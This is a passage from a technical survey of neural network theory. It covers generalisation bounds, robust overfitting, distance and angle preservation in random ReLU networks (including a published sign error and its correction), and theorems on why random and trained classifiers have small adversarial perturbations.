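Zhang and Louis recommend measuring properties of the function instead of the weights. Their example starts from the probability $P$ that a network with random weights fits the $m$ training examples. Apart from small terms, the error is at most $1-P^{1/m}$, so if $P=e^{-0.1m}$ the bound is about 10%. On two-class versions of three small image datasets, the bound gave useful values and ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty. But they had to approximate $P$ with a Gaussian process, a model of very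 wide networks, and the bound applies to a randomly drawn function that fits the data. It does not account for the optimiser or certify a particular deployed network.

Non-trivial bounds exist for large networks. The cell-based bound of 2025 is below 1 for ImageNet classifiers. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, gives non-trivial bounds for language models as large as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Lotfi's bounds depend on how far the model can be compressed and contain no Lipschitz constant.

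Tight bounds of this kind may not explain much. Zhang and Louis examined earlier compression bounds by Lotfi's group for image classifiers. Most of the bound's value came from the compressed network's training error, which was large even though the original network had almost no training error. The network complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data on either MNIST or CIFAR-10.

### Robust accuracy can overfit on its own

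All the comparisons so far concern errors on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy has its own generalisation error. Wu and Li define it as the expected worst-case loss on new data minus the average worst-case loss on the training data, where the worst case is taken over attacks that move each input by at most $\varepsilon$. A network can have a small generalisation error on unaltered inputs and a large one under attack, or the reverse.

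The covering argument shows why robustness needs more data than correct classification does. If a training example has an input margin of $\gamma$, a new example of the same class at distance $r<\gamma$ is classified correctly, with a margin of at least $\gamma-r$. To guarantee robustness at radius $\varepsilon$, $r$ must be less than $\gamma-\varepsilon$, so the width of the cells has to shrink by the factor $(\gamma-\varepsilon)/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.25$ and ten-dimensional data, this takes about 1,000 times as many cells.

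Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter documented the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They used adversarial training, which attacks each training image and then trains the network on the altered version. Soon after the learning rate was first reduced, robust accuracy on test images peaked and began to fall, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising. Accuracy on unaltered test images also kept improving, so the decline could not be detected from that measure alone.

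They saw this overfitting on four image datasets, including ImageNet, and two ways of measuring the size of an attack. Stopping training at the peak roughly matched the robust accuracy of nearly all the improvements to adversarial training published by then. Used alone, none of the usual remedies for overfitting, such as stronger weight penalties, did much better than stopping early.

A network's known Lipschitz constant holds for new inputs as well as training inputs, so only the score gap can shrink on new inputs. That shrinkage still matters, but more training data can reduce it, as LipNeXt's gains from generated images suggest.

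## Distance preservation in networks with random weights

Guaranteeing that a network keeps different inputs apart requires a lower bound on the distance between their outputs, and such bounds are hard to prove for trained weights. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, study random weights instead. Training usually starts from random weights, so their results describe a network before it has learned anything. This approach had a precedent in compressed sensing, where researchers studied random measurements to learn how few stable recovery requires, and later did better still with measurements fitted to the data.

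Each layer in their analysis multiplies its input $x$ by an $m\times n$ matrix $W$ and applies the ReLU $\rho$ to every coordinate of the result. The entries of $W$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $1/m$, and the layer adds no bias vector. With this variance, $W$ preserves the squared length of any given vector on average. The open question is how many neurons $m$ the layer needs to treat all distances within the data predictably.

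### Gaussian mean width

The answer depends on the size of the set $K$ of possible inputs, which Giryes and colleagues measure by its Gaussian mean width. If $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, this width is

$$\omega(K)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{u,v\in K}\,g\cdot(u-v)\Big].$$

For each $g$, the supremum is the extent of $K$ in the direction of $g$, multiplied by the length of $g$. The expectation averages this over all directions.

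A $k$-dimensional ball of radius 1 has a width of about $2\sqrt k$, because only the part of $g$ inside the ball's subspace affects the width, and that part has length about $\sqrt k$. The square of the width is therefore proportional to the dimension. A ten-dimensional ball has a width of about 6.2 whether it lies in a space of 20 dimensions or 150,000. Unlike the dimension, the width also depends on scale. A ball of radius 0.01 that extends in all 150,528 directions of an ImageNet photograph has a width of only about 7.8, so a little noise in every pixel adds no more to the width than a few large-scale directions do.

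For $M$ Gaussian clusters of dimension $k$ inside the unit ball, the width is of order $\sqrt{k+\log M}$. For signals of length at most 1 that combine $s$ out of $n$ dictionary elements, it is of order $\sqrt{s\log(n/s)}$. The square of the second width, $s\log(n/s)$, is also the number of random measurements that compressed sensing needs for sparse signals.

### Which side of each hyperplane

Compressed sensing normally records each measurement as a real number, but one-bit compressed sensing keeps only its sign. The length of the signal cannot be recovered from the signs, since $x$ and $2x$ produce the same signs, so the theory usually assumes signals of length 1.

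Each row of $W$ is perpendicular to a hyperplane through the origin, and the sign of that row's measurement shows which side of the hyperplane $x$ lies on. A random hyperplane separates two points at angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/\pi$. This is because the projection of the random row onto the plane through the two points and the origin points in a uniformly random direction, and the two signs differ only if this direction falls in one of two arcs of width $\theta$, out of a full circle of $2\pi$. The share of differing signs is therefore an estimate of $\theta/\pi$. With 1,000 hyperplanes and two points 60° apart, one expects about 333 differing signs, give or take 15, so the estimated angle should be within about 3° of the true angle.

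This calculation covers one pair of points chosen in advance, but the same hyperplanes have to work for every pair in $K$ at once. Plan and Vershynin (2011) proved in *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations* that on the order of $\omega(K)^2$ hyperplanes are enough for a fixed accuracy. This number can be far below $n$ for low-dimensional data.

Theorem 1 of Giryes and colleagues carries this result over to a network layer. A ReLU neuron is active, meaning that its output is positive, exactly when the measurement is positive, so the pattern of active and inactive neurons records all the signs. Suppose that $K$ lies on the unit sphere and that

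$$m\ge C\,\delta^{-6}\,\omega(K)^2$$

for a certain constant $C$. Then, with high probability, the share of neurons that are active for only one of two inputs differs from $\theta/\pi$ by at most $\delta$, for every pair of inputs in $K$. Two inputs with the same pattern must therefore lie close together. A companion theorem uses the same theory to reconstruct a layer's input from its output, with an error of order $\omega(K)/\sqrt m$.

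For the unit vectors of a ten-dimensional subspace, $\omega(K)^2$ is about 38, so an accuracy of $\delta=0.1$ requires a layer of 38 million neurons times the unspecified constant, whereas the large fully connected layers of AlexNet have 4,096. The true requirement may be much smaller. According to *Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2018), Plan and Vershynin conjectured that the number of hyperplanes needs to grow only as $\delta^{-2}$, which would reduce 38 million to 3,800. *Sharp estimates on random hyperplane tessellations* (2022) refutes a conjecture of this form for Gaussian hyperplanes with random offsets, which correspond to biases in a network, so some sets need more than $\omega(K)^2/\delta^2$ hyperplanes in that setting.

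Theorem 1 concerns only which neurons are active, so it would also hold for a layer that output ones and zeros. Because the next layer receives the actual values, the theorem cannot simply be applied layer by layer. Giryes and colleagues therefore study the Euclidean distances between the outputs.

### One random ReLU layer

Take two inputs $x$ and $y$ of length 1 at angle $\theta$, and let $w$ be one row of $W$. The squared distance between the outputs is a sum over rows of

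$$\big(\rho(w\cdot x)-\rho(w\cdot y)\big)^2=\rho(w\cdot x)^2+\rho(w\cdot y)^2-2\,\rho(w\cdot x)\,\rho(w\cdot y).$$

The number $w\cdot x$ has mean 0 and variance $1/m$, and the ReLU keeps it half of the time, so each squared output has expectation $1/(2m)$.

The product is nonzero only if the neuron is active for both inputs. The projection of $w$ onto the plane of $x$ and $y$ has an expected squared length of $2/m$ and a uniformly random direction. If $\varphi$ is its angle from $x$, both inner products are positive for $\varphi$ between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2-\theta$, and so

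$$\mathbb E\big[\rho(w\cdot x)\rho(w\cdot y)\big]=\frac2m\cdot\frac1{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2-\theta}\cos\varphi\,\cos(\varphi+\theta)\,d\varphi=\frac{\cos\theta+\psi(\theta)}{2m},$$

$$\psi(\theta)=\frac{\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

Adding up the $m$ rows gives

$$\mathbb E\,\|\rho(Wx)-\rho(Wy)\|^2=1-\cos\theta-\psi(\theta).$$

The squared distance between the inputs is $2-2\cos\theta$. Without $\psi$, the layer would halve every squared distance. The function $\psi$ is 0 at angle 0 and rises to 1 at 180°, so the layer shrinks distances more at larger angles. Giryes and colleagues printed the formula with $+\psi$ in place of $-\psi$, and the last column of the table shows what that would imply.

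| Angle between inputs | Squared distance before | Squared distance after | Ratio | Ratio with the printed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0° | near 0 | near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 90° | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 120° | 3.00 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 180° | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At one end of the table, the two inputs nearly coincide and activate almost the same neurons, so the ReLU zeroes almost the same half of the coordinates in both, and about half of the squared distance remains. At the other end, the inputs are opposite, $x$ and $-x$, and never activate the same neuron. Where $W$ alone would give $a$ and $-a$, which are $2a$ apart, the ReLU leaves $a$ and 0. This halves every coordinate of the difference, so a quarter of the squared distance remains.

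So far this is only an average for one pair. Theorem 3 covers all pairs at once and allows inputs of any length up to 1. With the sign corrected, its conclusion is that, with high probability,

$$\Big|\,\|\rho(Wx)-\rho(Wy)\|^2-\Big(\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2-\|x\|\,\|y\|\,\psi(\theta)\Big)\Big|\le\delta$$

for all $x$ and $y$ in $K$, provided that $m\ge C\delta^{-4}\omega(K)^4$. The proof first bounds the chance of a large deviation for one pair and then extends the result to a finite set of points that covers $K$. In places the paper has $\omega(K)^2$ as the condition, but the argument needs the fourth power. The chance of failure for one pair is of order $e^{-m\delta^2/4\omega^2}$, and the covering set contains up to $e^{c\,\omega^2/\delta^2}$ pairs for some constant $c$, so the total is small only if $m$ exceeds a multiple of $\omega^4/\delta^4$. For ten-dimensional data and $\delta=0.1$, this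 is about 14 million neurons, again times a constant.

### The stable embedding survives the correction

A lower bound on the output distance follows from the corrected formula. As a function of $\cos\theta$, $\psi$ is convex, so its graph lies below the straight line between its endpoints, and $\psi(\theta)\le(1-\cos\theta)/2$. Substituting this gives

$$\tfrac14\|x-y\|^2-\delta\;\le\;\|\rho(Wx)-\rho(Wy)\|^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2+\delta.$$

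In the original corollary, the factors were $\tfrac12$ and $1$. The random layer is still a stable embedding of the data, meaning that it neither expands nor contracts distances beyond fixed factors, up to the error $\delta$. Many networks start with weights larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$ to offset the half of each signal that the ReLU removes. The factors for squared distances are then $\tfrac12$ and $1$, so the layer keeps each distance at between 71% and 100% of its original size.

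Because of the additive error, the lower bound is positive only for inputs more than $2\sqrt\delta$ apart, so the theorem does not rule out that the layer maps closer inputs to the same output. With $\delta=0.1$, this threshold is 0.63, in a set whose diameter is at most 2.

### The classification claim does not

Giryes and colleagues also concluded from their formula that a random layer pulls each class together relative to the others without any training, which gave the paper its subtitle, *A Universal Classification Strategy?* Points of the same class usually form smaller angles with each other than points of different classes do, so a layer that shrank distances most at small angles would have this effect, and more layers would strengthen it. The last column of the table shows this pattern, but the correct ratios show the opposite.

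Suppose that two photographs of cats are 30° apart and that a cat and a lorry are 90° apart. At the input, the squared distance between the classes is 7.5 times the squared distance within the class. One random layer lowers this ratio to 5.7, whereas the printed formula predicts that it rises to 8.9. The cat and the lorry are still further apart than the two cats, so a classifier could tell them apart, but the layer has made this harder.

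Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, found the error by recomputing the expectation. The original paper multiplies the integral over directions by $1/\pi$, but the correct factor is $-2/\pi$. Even without the integral, the printed formula cannot be right, because it violates a simple bound. The outputs of a ReLU layer have no negative coordinates, so their inner product cannot be negative, and the squared distance between two outputs is at most the sum of their squared lengths. For unit inputs that sum is about 1, but the formula gives squared distances of 1.32 at 90° and 3 at 180°.

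Gulcu and Güngör conclude that random Gaussian weights cannot treat same-class and different-class points in the way classification requires, and that the behaviour of purely random networks does not help explain why trained ones succeed. They also quote six later papers that had adopted the claim in some form. In one of these, a review, Vidal and colleagues write that smaller angles shrink more and that depth strengthens the effect.

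In *Correction*, Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2020) agree that one of the formulas is wrong but maintain that the error affects only one claim of the original paper. As a count this is about right, since the theorems on hyperplanes, recovery and angles do not use the faulty sign, and the embedding needs only new constants. But the claim that fails is the only one that would have made random layers good for classification rather than just harmless. Giryes and colleagues had already qualified it in the original paper, where they point out that a random network ignores the labels, so if a point forms the same angle with a member of its own class and with a member of another, the network distorts both distances about equally. They leave telling such pairs apart to training.

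### Angles shrink with depth

Theorem 4 describes what a random layer does to angles. If every input has a length between $\beta$ and 1, then under the conditions of Theorem 3 the angle $\theta'$ between two outputs satisfies, with high probability,

$$\big|\cos\theta'-(\cos\theta+\psi(\theta))\big|\le\frac{15\,\delta}{\beta^2-2\delta}.$$

The sign in Theorem 4 is correct. Giryes and colleagues present the theorem as a consequence of Theorem 3, but they derive it from an inequality that has the right sign and contradicts the one in Theorem 3. Gulcu and Güngör noticed this and uphold Theorem 4. The error term is fairly large, about 0.15 for inputs of length close to 1 and $\delta=0.01$, so for perpendicular inputs the theorem guarantees only that the output angle is between 62° and 80°.

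If we ignore this error, we can apply the formula layer after layer. Perpendicular inputs have $\cos\theta=0$ and $\psi=1/\pi$, so after one layer the angle is $\arccos(1/\pi)$, or about 71°. It falls to 60° after two layers, 53° after three, 33° after eight and 22° after sixteen.

Small angles shrink much more slowly. Two inputs 10° apart are still about 7.7° apart after sixteen layers. If each layer rescales its output to length 1, the distance between the perpendicular inputs is 8.1 times the distance between the close ones at the start and 2.8 times after sixteen layers. The formula gives a larger output angle for a larger input angle, so the order of the angles never changes, but the angles become more similar with depth.

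For small angles, $\psi(\theta)$ is approximately $\theta^3/3\pi$, and the formula becomes $\theta'\approx\theta-\theta^2/3\pi$. Each layer therefore adds about $1/3\pi$ to $1/\theta$. After many layers, the angle is close to $3\pi/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of layers, and depends little on the initial angle. A very deep random network of this kind therefore maps all inputs to outputs that point in nearly the same direction.

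### The test on an ImageNet network

Giryes and colleagues checked the angle formula on a trained 19-layer network for ImageNet. They drew 30,000 pairs of images, 10,000 in each of the angle ranges 0 to 45°, 45 to 90° and 90 to 180°. They then measured the angle between the two representations of each pair after eight nonlinear layers and after all sixteen in the convolutional part of the network.

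For input angles below 45°, they approximate the formula by a constant shrinkage of 5% per layer. This predicts that the angle falls to $0.95^8=0.66$ of its original size after eight layers and to $0.95^{16}=0.44$ after sixteen. The measured ratios were centred very close to these values. For pairs that started above 90°, the ratio was about half that of the other pairs, as the theory also predicts, but large angles stayed larger than small ones.

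The agreement is surprisingly good, given that the theory doesn't cover this network's trained weights, convolutional layers, pooling or biases. The prediction is a rule of thumb, however, since the shrinkage per layer slows down as the angle falls. The exact formula gives 0.57 and 0.40 for a pair that starts at 45°, 0.67 and 0.51 for one at 30°, and 0.87 and 0.77 for one at 10°. The measured values therefore fit the formula if most of the pairs in the lowest range started between 30° and 45°, which is plausible for unrelated photographs.

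The test supports the angle formula but not the classification claim, because it does not distinguish pairs of the same class from pairs of different classes. Gulcu and Güngör accept its result as fully consistent with Theorem 4. The test also shows that a good classifier can contract the angle between typical images by more than half. Contraction therefore does not prevent good classification, as long as training keeps the classes apart where classification depends on it.

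### Layers of finite width

The $3\pi/\ell$ law treats each layer as infinitely wide, so that the random fluctuations average out. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, worked out the effect of a finite width $n$. For small angles, they find

$$\frac{\sin\theta_{\ell+1}}{\sin\theta_\ell}\approx\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\theta_\ell}{3\pi}-\frac1n\Big).$$

The first term in the exponent reproduces the infinite-width law. The term $1/n$ comes from the fluctuations and does not shrink with the angle. It dominates once the angle is below $3\pi/n$, which is about 2° for a width of 256. From then on, each layer multiplies the angle by about $e^{-1/n}$, so the angle decays exponentially. Under the infinite-width law, the angle reaches $3\pi/n$ after about $n$ layers, so the law stops being accurate when a network is about as deep as it is wide.

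Jakub and Nica compared their predictions with 5,000 random networks of width 256, using two inputs 0.1 radians (5.7°) apart. After 30 layers, a statistical test could not distinguish the predicted distribution of angles from the simulated one. The infinite-width law gives a single angle with no spread. In their formula, the variance of $\ln\sin^2\theta$ grows by about $8/n$ per layer, where $n$ is the width, so after 30 layers the angle in a particular network is typically up to 1.6 times larger or smaller than average. A width that makes the angle predictable after one layer may therefore be too small to make it predictable after 30.

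The contraction seems to matter for training. Jakub and Nica trained 45 fully connected architectures ten times each on MNIST, on small images of clothing and on CIFAR-10. Architectures with a smaller predicted angle at the last layer tended to have lower test accuracy. A follow-up, *Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance* (2023), adds that such networks seem to train less consistently, and suggests that a network has difficulty learning to distinguish inputs it initially maps to nearly the same output. The evidence is limited because each run made only one pass through the data, and the architectures differ in depth and width, which can affect training in other ways.

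A wide random linear layer preserves angles, so the contraction comes from the nonlinearity, and a nonlinearity closer to linear reduces it. Jakub and Nica cite 2022 work by Li and colleagues on leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a positive factor instead of replacing them with zero. Choosing this factor according to the network's depth can keep the angle between two inputs from vanishing.

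### Does the data stay low-dimensional?

Theorems 3 and 4 apply to one layer and require a width that depends on $\omega(K)$. To use them for the second layer, one has to know that the outputs of the first do not form a much larger set than its inputs. Giryes and colleagues address this in Theorem 6. Under the conditions of Theorem 1, they bound the covering number of the outputs by

$$N\big(\rho(WK),\varepsilon\big)\le N\!\left(K,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\omega(K)/\sqrt m}\right).$$

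The ReLU never moves two points further apart, so only $W$ can enlarge the balls that cover $K$. The most that $W$ can stretch a distance is taken to be a factor of $1+\omega(K)/\sqrt m$, where $\omega(K)$ is the mean width of $K$. Dudley's inequality, which bounds the mean width by an integral of $\sqrt{\log N(K,\varepsilon)}$ over $\varepsilon$, then limits how much the mean width can grow. For $M$ clusters of dimension $k$, it grows by a factor of at most $1+O(\sqrt{(k+\log M)/m})$ per layer, which is close to 1 for wide layers.

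The stated bound on the stretch does not hold for every set $K$. The width $\omega(K)$ measures the size of the set, but the factor by which $W$ stretches the difference between two points depends only on the direction of that difference. Let $K$ be a round patch of radius $r$ on the unit sphere in 10,000 dimensions, and let the layer have 100 neurons. As $r$ shrinks, $\omega(K)$ tends to zero, so the conditions of the theorem hold and the bound allows almost no stretching. But however small the patch is, the differences between its points cover nearly every direction, and a random matrix of this shape stretches some of them about elevenfold. A single ball of radius $r$ covers the patch, but the patch's image has a radius of about $10r$ even after the ReLU.

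The theorem does hold, up to constants, for the data models that Giryes and colleagues use as examples. The difference between two points from low-dimensional clusters, or between two sparse signals, lies in one of a limited number of low-dimensional subspaces, so $W$ cannot stretch it much. Data with a little noise in every coordinate are more like the patch. For them, the relevant width is that of the set of directions between points, which can be far larger than $\omega(K)$.

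Errors also accumulate from layer to layer, but the angle formula never amplifies them, because the derivative of $\cos\theta+\psi(\theta)$ with respect to $\cos\theta$ is $1-\theta/\pi$, which lies between 0 and 1. After $q$ layers, the total error in the cosine is therefore at most $q$ times the error of a single layer.

### How many training examples

Giryes and colleagues also use the embedding to estimate how much training data a network needs. They consider a simple form of training called screening, in which one generates many random networks and keeps the best. The training examples should represent all the data, in the sense that every possible input lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some example. Because the network roughly preserves distances, its outputs for the examples then also represent its outputs for everything else. The number of examples is the covering number $N(K,\varepsilon)$,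 which Sudakov's inequality bounds by

$$N(K,\varepsilon)\le e^{\,c\,\omega(K)^2/\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant $c$. Since $\omega(K)^2$ is proportional to the intrinsic dimension of the data, the estimate grows exponentially with that dimension. Giryes and colleagues had already published the same estimate in their short note of 2014.

The exponential comes from the geometry of coverings and has little to do with neural networks. For a ten-dimensional ball and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the direct estimate of the covering number was 17 trillion. Sudakov's inequality uses only the width of the set, so it gives a much weaker bound, $e^{3800}$ with $c=1$. The margin bound of Sokolić and colleagues grows exponentially for the same reason, and it also requires an input margin, which the embedding does nothing to ensure.

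Giryes and colleagues themselves call the exponential dependence too pessimistic. They mention a result by Arora and colleagues that requires far fewer examples but assumes that a network of a known form generated the data. They also expect that training mainly has to deal with points near the boundaries between classes, which would make most of the covering unnecessary. Their estimate gives enough examples to cover the data, but a classifier can often learn from far fewer. For example, learning to separate two classes on opposite sides of a hyperplane in $k$ dimensions takes a number of examples roughly proportional to $k$.

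## Why preserving distances does not prevent adversarial examples

A wide random ReLU layer roughly preserves the distances within a low-dimensional data set, but this does not make random networks robust. A series of theorems since 2020 shows that in a typical random network, changing the input by about $1/\sqrt n$ of its length, where $n$ is the number of input coordinates, is enough to reverse the decision. Both results can hold because the first concerns distances between hidden-layer outputs, while the decision depends on a score computed from those outputs.

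### The calculation for one layer

A layer $\rho(Wx)$ of $m$ neurons, whose weights are Gaussian with variance $1/m$, receives an input $x$ of length 1 in $n$ dimensions. A random vector $u$ of length 1 turns the layer's output into a score, $f(x)=u\cdot\rho(Wx)$, and the sign of the score is the label.

The ReLU removes about half of the squared length, so the hidden output has length $1/\sqrt2$. The inner product of a random unit vector in $m$ dimensions with any fixed unit vector is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The score is therefore small:

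$$|f(x)|\approx\frac1{\sqrt{2m}}.$$

The gradient of the score is $W^\top Du$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. About half of the neurons are active, so $Du$ also has length $1/\sqrt2$. Each of the $n$ entries of the gradient then has variance $1/(2m)$, which gives

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{2m}}.$$

If the slope stays the same along the way, the score reaches zero after a distance of

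$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}\approx\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

The width $m$ cancels. For $n=10{,}000$ the distance is 0.01, or 1% of the input's length. The score is approximately Gaussian over the choice of weights, so the boundary lies within 2% for about 95% of such networks. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a 1% perturbation changes each pixel by about 1% of the typical pixel value.

Random noise has to be much stronger than an adversarial perturbation to have the same effect. The slope in a random direction is typically $\sqrt n$ times smaller than the slope along the gradient, here 100 times, so the noise must be about as long as the input. Szegedy's group saw the same kind of difference on handwritten digits.

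The cause is a small score, not a large Lipschitz constant. If $m$ is also 10,000, the gradient has length 0.71 and the spectral norm of $W$ is about 2, so the Lipschitz constant is at most about 2. The score is only 0.007. The certified radius for a single score is $|f|/L$, which is at least 0.0035 here, so the certificate is valid but small.

### The theorems and their conditions

The calculation assumes that the gradient hardly changes over the distance travelled, which is the difficult part to prove. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved it for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, and conjectured that this condition was unnecessary. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed the condition for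 two-layer networks, except for a small range of widths near $n$. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width.

| Theorem | Depth | Width | Activation | Attack |
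|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | any fixed depth | each layer a vanishing fraction of the previous one | ReLU | gradient flow (many tiny steps) |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers | less than exponential in $n$ | smooth | one gradient step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers | from about $n\log^2 n$ to about $e^{n^{0.24}}$ | ReLU | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | any fixed depth | no layer exponentially wider than another | ReLU | one gradient step |
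| Montanari and Wu | any fixed depth | any, if all widths grow with $n$ | nearly all in use | one gradient step |

In every case the distance is of order $1/\sqrt n$ times the input's length, up to logarithmic or very slowly growing factors. If the input is fixed before the weights are drawn, the attack succeeds with high probability. Daniely and Schacham point out that most inputs from any distribution are therefore vulnerable, even if some other classifier would be robust on the same data. The vulnerability thus comes from the network. The theorems do not show that the attack makes the network less accurate, since the labels of a random network are arbitrary to begin with.

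The attack works because these networks are almost linear at the relevant scale. Changing an input by 1% rotates it by at most about 0.01 radians, so by the hyperplane argument roughly 0.3% of the neurons switch on or off. The others keep computing the same linear function. This stable pattern of active neurons, an advantage in the embedding theory, allows a single gradient step to succeed.

Near-linearity also lets some perturbations reverse the network's decisions on many inputs. Bubeck and colleagues remark that their proof for ReLU networks would work with a direction that does not depend on the input. In the one-layer example, this direction is $W^\top u$. The score's slope along it is about 71% of the steepest slope, so adding or subtracting the same vector, about $1.4/\sqrt n$ times as long as the input, reverses most decisions.

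### Very deep and convolutional networks

The condition of fixed depth cannot simply be dropped. Bartlett and colleagues prove that when the depth is at least $n^3$ and the widths are in a suitable range, the score is almost the same for all inputs of length 1, with probability at least 0.9. This happens because angles shrink with depth. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but only because it gives every input the same label.

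Montanari and Wu explain that adversarial examples exist in networks of any depth if each label covers a fixed share of the sphere of possible inputs. The reason is isoperimetry. Of all ways to divide a sphere into equal halves, a cut into two hemispheres leaves the fewest points near the boundary, and even then, in 10,000 dimensions, 99.7% of the unit sphere lies within 0.03 of the boundary. This argument applies to every classifier, random or trained, but it assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, and photographs are not. It also doesn't give a way to find the examples. Montanari and Wu expect a single gradient step to work less well in deep networks, because their scores vary less smoothly.

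*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) applies isoperimetry to the group of rotations instead of the inputs. Applying the same rotation to the channel values at every position of an image doesn't change the distribution of a random convolutional network's scores. The theorem that adversarial examples exist covers ReLU networks of fixed depth and networks of any depth with odd activations, those with $\sigma(-t)=-\sigma(t)$. Odd activations give $f(-x)=-f(x)$, so the network cannot assign the same label to every input.

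That proof does not show how to find the perturbation, and the distance it guarantees is not always the smallest possible. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) improve on both points for networks with smooth activations and fixed depth. With probability at least 0.95, one gradient step reverses the decision at a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is now the total number of input values. They note that this order is essentially the best possible, since even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of that order.

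Neither theorem describes an ordinary image network well. Both require many input channels, but a colour photograph has only three. Daniely and Mehalel also require that the number of channels not grow much from layer to layer, but the first layer of an image network usually increases it from three to dozens.

### Where the inference from stability to robustness fails

A stable embedding keeps the hidden outputs of different inputs apart, but it does not determine where the decision boundary lies between them. In the example with $n=m=10{,}000$, the hidden output has length 0.71 and lies 0.007 from the hyperplane where the score is zero. The attack changes the label by moving the hidden output at most 0.02, which is small relative to its length.

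With a better readout, the same random layer can classify a pair of inputs robustly. Two perpendicular inputs of length 1 have hidden outputs about 0.83 apart, so a boundary halfway between the outputs is about 0.41 from each. Since the layer stretches distances by a factor of at most about 2, each input has a certified radius of about 0.2, which is 20 times the distance at which the random readout typically fails. Whether one readout can do this for a whole data set depends on how the classes are arranged, which the embedding theorem does not address.

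A second obstacle is that the bound of Giryes and colleagues, with the sign corrected, controls squared distances between outputs only up to an additive error $\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$, two almost identical inputs can have outputs 0.32 apart, which is about 45 times the score in the example. $\delta$ must be at most 0.0001 to keep the error no larger than the square of a perturbation of 0.01. The theorem would then require about $10^{19}$ neurons, times an unknown constant, for ten-dimensional data.

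The guarantee also covers only pairs of points in the data set $K$, while an attacker can move outside it. Suppose that $K$ consists of the unit vectors in a $k$-dimensional subspace. The part of the gradient inside the subspace has length about $\sqrt{k/(2m)}$, so an attacker restricted to the subspace must move about $1/\sqrt k$. For $k=10$ this distance is 0.32, compared with 0.01 without the restriction, although the linear estimate is imprecise over such a long distance. The network is therefore fairly robust to changes within the subspace. Almost all of its weakness comes from directions in which the data do not vary, which account for about 99.9% of the gradient's squared length.

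Enlarging $K$ to include all perturbations of length 0.01 would make the theorem cover the attacked inputs. For a ten-dimensional unit ball, this would raise the Gaussian mean width only from 6.2 to 8.2. However, the theorem's additive error would still be much larger than the change the attack requires.

### From random to trained networks

Training does not necessarily reduce a network's sensitivity to changes perpendicular to the data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies networks trained on data that lie in a linear subspace. Each gradient update to a neuron's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in the same subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore stays at its random initial value, and the paper proves that this gives the network a large input gradient perpendicular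 to the data. The bound on this gradient grows with the share of directions that the data do not use. Weight decay would shrink this part of the weights, because the network's outputs on the training data do not depend on it. The theorem describes an idealised case, since real images lie only approximately in a low-dimensional set, and that set is curved.

Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 result by Vardi and colleagues that does not require a subspace. A two-layer ReLU network with $n$ inputs is not robust if gradient flow trains it to classify every training example correctly and there are at most $\sqrt n$ examples. For ImageNet photographs with 150,528 values, the result covers at most 387 training examples, while the actual training set has 1.28 million.

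Experiments suggest that the scale of the distances carries over to trained networks better than the proofs do. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd from even digits, with every MNIST image rescaled to length 28. At that length, the scale $1/\sqrt n$ corresponds to a distance of 1. They found an adversarial example within a few units for most of 1,000 digits. For ImageNet photographs, the scale is about 0.26% of the input's length. Zou's group changed the label that a copy of AlexNet gave with a perturbation of about 1% of the input's length, which is four times the scale but still tiny.

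However, trained networks can withstand perturbations larger than this scale. With colour values between 0 and 1, $1/\sqrt n$ of a photograph's length is roughly 0.5, but LipNeXt correctly classifies 22.4% of ImageNet test images with a certified radius of at least 1. Its training controls both the Lipschitz constant and the score gap, whereas nothing makes the gap large in a random network.

The mechanism may also change during training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear around their inputs. Bubeck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on attacked images made networks fairly robust to attacks that take a single gradient step, but not to attacks that take several. Near-linearity cannot fully explain why those networks remain vulnerable.

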